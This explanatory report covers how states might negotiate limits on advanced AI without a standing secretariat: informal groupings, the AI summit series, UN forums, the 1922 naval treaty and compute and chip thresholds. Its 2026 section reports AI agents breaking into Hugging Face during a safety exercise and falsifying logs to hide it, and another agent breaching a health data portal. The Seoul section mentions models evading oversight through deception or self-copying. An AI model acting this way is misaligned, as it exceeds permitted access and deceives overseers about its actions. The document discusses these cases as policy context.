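# Negotiating Limits on Advanced AI Among Several States Without a Standing Secretariat

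## What does it mean to negotiate AI limits without a standing secretariat?

In negotiations on limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on what developers of the most capable AI systems may do, and under what conditions. Many international agreements rely on a standing secretariat. This permanent staff, independent of any one member state, convenes meetings, keeps records and supports or checks compliance. No such staff exists for limits on advanced AI. States that want to settle limits before anyone creates one have to run the talks themselves and divide the administrative work among hosts, chairs and foreign ministries. Researchers have thought a good deal about what body might eventually result. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and lists as an open question whether an informal club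 would be enough at first.

### What the talks would be about

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers and researchers also use the term "frontier AI", and US official texts have used "super intelligence" since September 2026. A single general-purpose system can write software, answer a chemistry question and operate a web browser. Many of these systems can work as agents, which means that a user sets a goal and the system carries out the steps online by itself.

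A company makes such a system by training it. Computers process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It appeals to would-be treaty writers because it is tied to physical things. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to put them in and a great deal of electricity. But training compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. A treaty could instead use a capability threshold, which is a defined level of tested ability at which an obligation applies.

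Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. It includes inspections and the use of national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The main worry behind verification is breakout, in which a party moves rapidly past an agreed limit, either in secret or after leaving the agreement.

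### Why governments took up the question in 2026

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by the US broadcaster VOA. VOA added that Australia later reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued that rapid progress towards global AI governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The July breach arguably fell short of a crisis, but it gave officials a concrete case to cite. After a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework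 for AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told ministers that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

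By early December 2026 these warnings had not led to any known multilateral agreement that limits advanced AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Britain's hope that the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the British presidency in 2027. The compact is meant to be signed at the November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Several states could also have an unpublished understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed one between two states in November, when he said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. It covers the military use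 of AI, not its development by companies. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). That position counts against any limits, and especially against a new international agency.

### What a secretariat does, and who does it otherwise

States negotiating without a standing secretariat still need someone to set dates, book rooms, invite delegations and find interpreters. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) describes the main ways informal groups do this without permanent staff. Australia and France host the annual meetings of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The G20 chair passes between states on a fixed schedule, and each chair supplies a temporary secretariat.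 The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism keeps a "virtual" secretariat that can only organise meetings.

Every delegation must receive the same version of each proposal, or the talks lose days to confusion about which draft is current. A group without a secretariat can choose one member government as a point of contact to circulate documents and messages to the rest. That government tends to end up with the fullest archive, so the group also comes to rely on it for records of earlier talks. If the chair rotates and nobody keeps a central archive, each new chair depends on whatever files its predecessor hands over.

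Without a standing secretariat, drafting falls mostly to the chair. In a formal organisation, staff lawyers can compare proposals and suggest wording that no delegation has to propose itself. Here the chair's diplomats do that work. They can divide the subject among working groups, smaller bodies of officials or experts that each draft one part and report to the full meeting. The chair then maintains a rolling text, a single draft revised after each round of talks, until the full meeting adopts it. Many such meetings decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. Drafting also gives the chair influence. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in the conference draft of *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, observe that rotating hosts often want more freedom to set the agenda of their own meeting, and they count this among the disadvantages of having no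 permanent staff.

If the talks end in a treaty, one or more governments can serve as its depositary. The depositary keeps the signed original, records which states have ratified the treaty (confirmed that it binds them, after any approval they need at home), and notifies the others when a state joins or leaves. The job is clerical and gives the depositary no authority to judge whether any state is cheating.

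Custody of data and verification are harder to hand from one state to another. An AI agreement might require its parties to declare large data centres or training runs, and those declarations would contain commercial and military secrets. The parties could exchange them directly, leave them with one government they all trust, or lodge them with an existing organisation. To verify compliance, each state could monitor the others with its national technical means, or the group could ask a body that already has inspectors to lend them.

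States without a secretariat of their own have long borrowed office support. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade rules of 1947, used the secretariat planned for an International Trade Organization that never came into being. Vabulas and Snidal count it as an informal organisation for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The Alliance of Small Island States uses the UN offices of whichever country holds its chair. Neither group needed its hosts to inspect secret facilities, so neither is much of a guide to whether states could borrow verification in the same way.

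### Informal organisations and why states choose them

A group of states that meets regularly and runs itself without a standing secretariat is an informal intergovernmental organisation. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, developed the concept to explain important bodies such as the G7 and G20, which older theories tended to miss because they focused on treaties and headquarters. Under their definition, the members are states, they share an expectation about the group's purpose without creating it through a binding agreement, and they meet regularly without an independent secretariat, headquarters or permanent staff. A formal intergovernmental organisation, by contrast, has a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat.

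The 2020 paper tightened this by requiring at least three states, expectations that the members have made explicit (in a communiqué, for instance), and representatives senior enough to make political commitments, such as heads of government, ministers or ambassadors. A network of national AI testing institutes that compares methods would fail the last condition, however useful its work, because its members cannot commit their governments to a limit.

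In a later book chapter, *Soft Pooling* (2024), Vabulas and Snidal distinguish pooling, in which states take decisions collectively, from delegation, in which they authorise an international body to act. States in an informal organisation practise a soft form of pooling, without legal obligations, and do not delegate.

The 2013 article lists several reasons for states to like this arrangement: flexibility, protection of sovereignty, close control of information, speed through lower short-term costs, less bureaucracy, and the handling of uncertainty in a crisis. Most of these apply readily to AI. Governments that disagree about how fast the technology is moving will want to be able to revise what they have said. They will also hesitate to describe their best models or chip stocks in a meeting where an independent staff takes the minutes.

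The reasons for a formal body are fewer but important. A permanent staff can act independently, and Vabulas and Snidal note that states sometimes value this when they need a neutral party or have trouble making their commitments credible. Both needs arise in any agreement where one side gains by cheating. But this independence also puts states off, because a staff with its own expertise and budget can develop its own aims.

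A dataset of 149 informal organisations that accompanies the 2020 paper shows how states weigh these considerations in practice. Security is the main focus of 32 percent of them, compared with 4 percent of formal organisations. This surprised scholars who had expected states to prefer binding, formal arrangements when the stakes are high. Vabulas and Snidal attribute it to sensitivity about sovereignty, the wish for secrecy, and security goals that have become shorter-term, with coalitions that sometimes change. They also found that informal organisations last. States could easily formalise or abandon them, but mostly do neither.

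The dataset covers groups that left a public record, so small and secretive ones are probably under-represented. By design, its definition of these organisations does not require them to be effective, so a group can enter the count, and stay in it for decades, without changing what any member does. The dataset is good evidence that governments prefer informality for sensitive subjects, but it does not show whether the resulting agreements hold.

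Scholars disagree about whether formal organisations or informal groups are better at protecting secrets. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in 2018 that formal organisations with strong arrangements for handling information are especially well suited to keeping sensitive intelligence. Vabulas and Snidal reply that states have built many informal groups around nuclear exports and nuclear security, and protect their secrets by not giving a strong secretariat access to them. This shows what states often choose, but it does not fully answer Carnegie and Carson. An exporters' group mostly shares information among like-minded governments, whereas limits on AI would require rivals to disclose information to each other, and rivals may find a trusted custodian more useful than friends do.

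### From a single conference to a full agency

A negotiation format is the set of rules on who takes part, who chairs, who drafts what and how decisions are made. Formats range from a single meeting to an agency with thousands of staff. Vabulas and Snidal arrange them by formality, and the order below broadly follows theirs.

| Format | Example | How it meets | Who does the office work |
|---|---|---|---|
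| One-off conference | Plaza meeting on exchange rates, 1985 | Once | The host |
| Talks towards one agreement | Six-Party Talks | In rounds, for a limited period | The host |
| Regular summits | G20 | Every year, with no end date | The rotating chair |
| Treaty talks with UN support | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | In Geneva, under a treaty | UN staff |
| Full agency | International Atomic Energy Agency | All year round | Its own permanent staff |

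The Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme count as "formal consultations" in this scheme because the parties shared the goal of a formal agreement and met for a limited time. The G20 ranks one step higher because its members expect to keep meeting whatever happens at any one summit. The International Atomic Energy Agency is at the top, with a founding treaty, a headquarters and inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

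The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons falls in between. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes it as a four-decade-old treaty body whose protocols cover particularly inhumane weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. In November 2026, states extended its talks on autonomous weapons for two more years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Because UN staff support the convention's meetings, these talks are a comparison for AI talks without a secretariat, not an example of them.

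Legal formality and staffing vary separately, so a single scale from informal to formal can't show both. The Convention legally binds its parties but has little machinery. The G20 has no treaty, yet its officials prepare each summit through a long series of meetings. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge the problem, and the 2020 paper gives examples of mixed cases: the Asia-Pacific Group has a secretariat but no treaty, while the Euro-Group has had a treaty but no secretariat since 2009.

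States could limit AI through a binding treaty without a secretariat, because the members of an informal group can sign one as contracting parties even though the group itself has no legal standing. Amending the treaty would be difficult. Vabulas and Snidal point out that without an organisation that has rules for making small changes, all the parties must renegotiate. A limit written in FLOP would need amending early. If developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less training compute, the limit has to come down, and every party has to agree to the new number. If the negotiating group disbanded after signature, some government must first persuade the others to meet again.

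## What have governments' AI meetings produced so far?

No group of states has yet agreed on a limit for advanced AI, but governments have met often to discuss the technology. Since 2023 their main venue has been a series of summits that moves from one host country to the next and has no secretariat. The host government picks the theme, pays most of the bills and leads the drafting. Unlike a rotating chair, the role of host follows no set schedule, so the series depends on a country volunteering. The guest list also changes each time, so the series is a looser arrangement than the G20. The table shows who endorsed the main text at each of the four summits so far.

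| Summit | Host | Endorsers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | France | 64 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

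### From safety to impact

The British government focused the first summit on the risks of the most capable models. The summit's joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), states that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers. Each country kept control of its own policy, and the signatories accepted that their approaches might differ. The only step they set a date for was another meeting in 2024.

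A smaller group dealt with testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let officials test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the news outlet Politico checked this promise and reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the agreed access. The scientific work went better. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament announced a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his team published an interim version in time for the next summit.

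The Seoul summit brought governments closest to discussing a limit. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the ministers' statement in full. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. They were already considering models that could give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

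These come close to capability thresholds, but the ministers did not say what anyone would have to do once a model crossed one. Nor did they assign any person or office to collect proposals during the nine months before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the statement as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. It added that Chinese representatives had joined the discussions, although China did not sign.

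At Seoul, companies made firmer promises than governments did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said each company would set the level of risk beyond which it would not release a model, and governments would work out together where risks become severe. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more firms had joined by February 2025. But each company can change its own threshold, and nothing in the governments' Seoul texts gives anyone else the power to object.

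France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and safety became one theme among several. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the joint statement's priorities, which include safe and trustworthy AI, market concentration, jobs and sustainability, but not the Seoul thresholds. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that the summit also launched an observatory on the energy impact of AI, steered by the International Energy Agency. This follow-up was unusual for the series because a body with permanent staff took it on.

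Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed in Paris. Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would sign up only to initiatives in its national interest. Nine months earlier, both governments had endorsed the plan for thresholds. In a forum with no fixed membership, a government that dislikes the host's text can decline to sign it and still attend the next year.

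Both came back in New Delhi, where the text was easier to sign. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". On security, the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Much of the rest takes note of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of testing tools and a charter on wider access to AI resources. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Many had hoped that the summit would help middle powers shape the technology. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that some of those who wanted a real shift in governance left with mixed feelings, after a week that produced far more investment than binding commitment.

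Sources differ on how many endorsers the New Delhi declaration has. The declaration's own list has 89 names. Daily Sabah counted 88 at the close of the summit, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries plus the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* has 91 countries and organisations. Late endorsements may explain the differences. The discrepancy hardly matters for a declaration without obligations, but an agreement limiting AI would need a depositary whose list everyone accepts.

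The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the promises became weaker. This may be partly because governments are more willing to sign what requires nothing of them, but the later summits were also much larger, and many of the newcomers had different reasons for caring about AI.

### Testing institutes and the G7

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also called for an international network to advance the science of AI safety, building on the public institutes that test AI models. They suggested that the institutes could share information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was again not part of the group working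 on testing. Members have since run joint tests of how models behave in different languages and as agents. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The British institute coordinates the network, a role close to that of a point of contact.

The new name describes the work fairly well. Testers can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on what should follow from a high score, so governments can easily accept their cooperation. This cooperation would still be useful later, because a capability threshold means little if two laboratories get different results from testing the same model. But the institutes have no authority to choose the threshold.

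The G7 has mostly asked companies, not states, to make commitments. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and the members produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies can report on how they follow the code through a voluntary framework, but they choose what to disclose. The G7 has no secretariat and relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries with a large staff in Paris, to run the framework all year.

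Political backing for the process has been uneven. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian a month later did not mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The leaders had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies, and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

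### Military AI

Governments have held separate talks on the military use of AI. The Netherlands started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Some participants expected the Spanish meeting to be the last, but Kenya has since offered to host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The United States gathered considerable support from like-minded states for a separate political declaration on responsible military use of AI, then suspended the effort.

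The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. A resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges at the UN in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. These exchanges had UN support and therefore serve here as a comparison. Most states there wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state may join. The three largest military powers took different positions:

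- The United States voted against the resolution and stayed away. It had argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.
- Russia also voted against, but it attended and submitted a working paper. It would accept a dialogue based on consensus that included all the big powers, and it called REAIM "destructive".
- China voted in favour, attended and supported a new UN process.

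The choice of forum therefore affected who came. Hosts who ran their own summits could leave Russia out and still keep some American interest. Moving the subject to the UN brought Russia into the talks, but the United States stayed away. Just Security notes that the United States supports REAIM less than before but has not rejected it in the way it has rejected a UN role in AI governance generally.

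### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the main civilian comparison, since all 193 member states can attend and UN officials support it. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls it a "non-negotiating format". Governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups exchange views for two days a year and review the panel's evidence, but they do not draft treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and on offices that already have other work.

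Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments gave their top ranking to capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking helps explain how the summit agenda changed between Bletchley and New Delhi. A government with no frontier developers at home has few companies to restrain and much to gain from access to computing power, and forums with wider membership include more such governments.

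The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, argued that governance has to start from independent science that people can trust and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. China promoted its own institution the same month. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Chinese industry minister Li Lecheng called for openness and a jointly built "global industrial ecosystem" at a Geneva AI summit held by the International Telecommunication Union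 (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. In these reported remarks, no official from the United States, the EU or China proposed a limit on the development of advanced AI.

The scientific panel has forty members from all five UN regions. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, presented at the Dialogue, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

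In July the panel planned interim briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. In September it released one on AI safety and the loss of human control. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief on the day the leaders of Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. He urged states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. His proposal goes well beyond what the Dialogue may do, and it did not come from the panel or from states meeting in Geneva. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

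### No bargaining yet over a limit

Nearly all of these forums readily produced declarations and shared science, and testing methods have also made steady progress. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products. A Chinese state-backed academy now leads an effort to build a testing system based on the standard. States can take part in such work without giving anything up or having to trust a rival's word. But the work is not entirely neutral, because, as Stokel-Walker observes, whoever writes a benchmark influences which systems count as safe.

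No forum has opened negotiations on limiting advanced AI, and limits would fall mainly on companies in two countries. Ministers at Seoul raised the question of how dangerous a model must be before its risks count as severe, which negotiators could have taken up. But governments then met in Paris and issued a statement about other things. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons consider prohibitions, but only on weapons.

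Political will and a mandate to negotiate seem to have been scarcer than the administrative support a secretariat provides. A small permanent staff could have kept the Seoul proposals moving between summits by asking for drafts and putting them on the agenda in Paris, but it could not have made the United States or Britain sign. The Dialogue has UN officials to support it but still cannot negotiate a limit, because the General Assembly did not set it up for that purpose. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said in July that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 member states "almost impossible".

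Most of this record predates the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, so it may understate what governments would now consider. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that Switzerland made its offer to host during the New Delhi summit, and that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and estimates that the main event will cost around six million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is coordinating the Swiss ministries' preparations.

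According to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in 2028. A similar handover from the Seoul meeting to the Paris meeting failed. Switzerland plans to invite mainly ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government, along with representatives of the earlier hosts, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). The earlier hosts could provide some of the institutional memory that the meetings otherwise lack.

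Rösti favours minimal regulation, which makes a proposal for limits from the Swiss chair unlikely. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that members of every group in the lower house of parliament have asked for the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government has recommended accepting their motion. If the government acts on it, the Geneva summit could return to the thresholds that ministers left unfinished in Seoul.

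## What exactly would states agree to limit?

A limit needs a unit that every party will count the same way. "Dangerous AI" can't be counted this way, and neither could "naval power" a century ago. Before five governments could agree to limit their navies in 1922, they had to settle what to count, and their choice shaped how they competed for the next fourteen years.

### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921. Its chairman, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates in his opening speech by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, some still under construction, if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. Under his plan the three navies would give up sixty-six ships, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons, and build no new ones for ten years.

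Hughes proposed measuring a navy's strength by the total tonnage of its capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. Naval planners generally believed that these ships would decide a war. The ships were also hard to hide, since a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés and journalists could watch.

The negotiators still had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. A warship weighs much more with full fuel tanks, so counting fuel would have penalized the American and British navies, which sailed long distances. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores aboard but no fuel or reserve boiler water. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than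 eight inches.

Hughes first suggested 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. But Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the others wanted new ships to match it. The final ceilings were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American figure and got 60. It accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

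The five governments signed in February 1922 and, with a few exceptions, stopped building capital ships. They had not agreed to limit the total tonnage of any type of ship smaller than an aircraft carrier, in part because France would not accept the proposed limits on submarines. The only limits on cruisers were 10,000 tons per ship and eight-inch guns. Navies designed cruisers to reach those limits and competed in cruisers instead of capital ships. A conference in Geneva tried to set the missing tonnage limits in 1927 and failed, mainly because Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States preferred fewer, heavier ones.

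In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. All five powers extended the building holiday to the end of 1936, but France and Italy stayed out of the new limits on smaller ships. By then, many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next conference when the others refused it an equal ceiling.

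Tonnage limits worked for the ships they covered, but the rivalry moved to other ships. The limits also fixed a ranking that the third-placed power would not accept permanently. AI negotiators would face both problems and a third. Hughes could offer to give up ships that his own government owned, but Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that many competing private companies drive AI development in the United States. A government would have to find a way to regulate such firms before it could keep a promise to restrain them.

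### Training compute

Most proposals for an international agreement would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Supporters see the threshold as an initial filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely, not as proof that they are dangerous.

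The thresholds in the proposals reviewed here differ by a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP (a one followed by 21 zeros), Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Domestic rules have started at the top of that range. The EU's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

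The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has worked out its numbers in more detail than most. Its draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, cites as a precedent the Washington treaty's list of ships to be scrapped. It measures chips in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

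| What a developer has or does | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before starting, with the training code |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Linked chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Keep them in a declared, monitored site |

The drafters call these figures guesses that need more study, but the limits are very strict. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times the threshold for the ban. States that adopted the draft would stop frontier development except for uses that a new agency considered safe.

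The chip threshold helps enforce the training threshold. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip threshold could not quickly train a banned model.

Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, and it is also hard to delimit. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should include post-training (further training after a model's main run) and the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. If a treaty caps only the main run, developers can shift compute to the other two, much as navies turned to cruisers. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit on post-training, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty. The draft doesn't count running a finished model for longer on each problem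 as training.

An equal cap would probably constrain the United States most, because its companies would have to leave the most computing power idle. It would favour developers who use computing power most efficiently. American export controls on chips have given Chinese firms a strong reason to learn to do this. But unless negotiators dealt separately with large models trained before the treaty, companies would keep them, and the United States would benefit.

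### How a fixed cap loses force

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a compute cap would have to come down. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of five to fourteen months. They measured how well models predict text, so dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate.

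If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years a training run at a fixed cap can achieve what once took *g*ᵗ times as much compute. The table applies this to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The slower rate is close to the central estimate. The faster one is just outside the measured range but worth considering because AI systems now do part of the research.

| Gain per year | What the cap permits after two years | Cap needed by then to keep the original limit |
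|---|---|---|
| 3 times | What once took 9 times the compute | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | What once took 36 times the compute | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

At the faster rate, a developer could stay within the cap and still build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

If the parties cut the cap to keep up, they would also have to lower the chip threshold, because sixteen H100s could complete a run of 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in about three weeks. Each cut would extend the limits to smaller companies and university laboratories, whose machines are harder to find and whose work governments have less reason to restrict.

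Proposals differ on how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it might need revising every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of a new agency could change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which a council would have to approve the change.

States without a secretariat have no such official. They could instead write a schedule into the treaty, under which the cap falls by, say, two-thirds every year unless the parties agree otherwise. If they decide by consensus, a single government can block every reduction in a fixed cap, but with a schedule it can only block attempts to slow or stop the reductions. The London treaty of 1930 had a clause that let limits rise. If naval building by an outside power threatened a party's security, that party could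 notify the others and raise its own tonnage, and they could then raise theirs in proportion.

A schedule still depends on a forecast. If efficiency improves more slowly than the negotiators expected, the treaty becomes stricter every year even though no one decided it should. The parties would need the annual review anyway, but a missed meeting would do less damage than it would without a schedule.

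### Chips

Governments could also limit how many advanced chips each country has. These chips come from a few suppliers, and limiting their number would cover both training models and running them. Running them matters because the number of AI agents a country can run at once depends on how many chips it has.

Chips differ in power, so a treaty would need a common measure like the standard ton of 1922. MIRI's draft uses the H100-equivalent. It counts separate chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Without a rule like this, an owner could split a large cluster into small ones and go on using it as before. Each party would have 120 days to move its clusters into declared sites, and would then update its register at least every 90 days.

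A chip count doesn't show what the chips are used for, because the same cluster can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or run a bank's customer service. A national ceiling on chips would also have to cover companies that rent them in another country, or it would move the data centres abroad.

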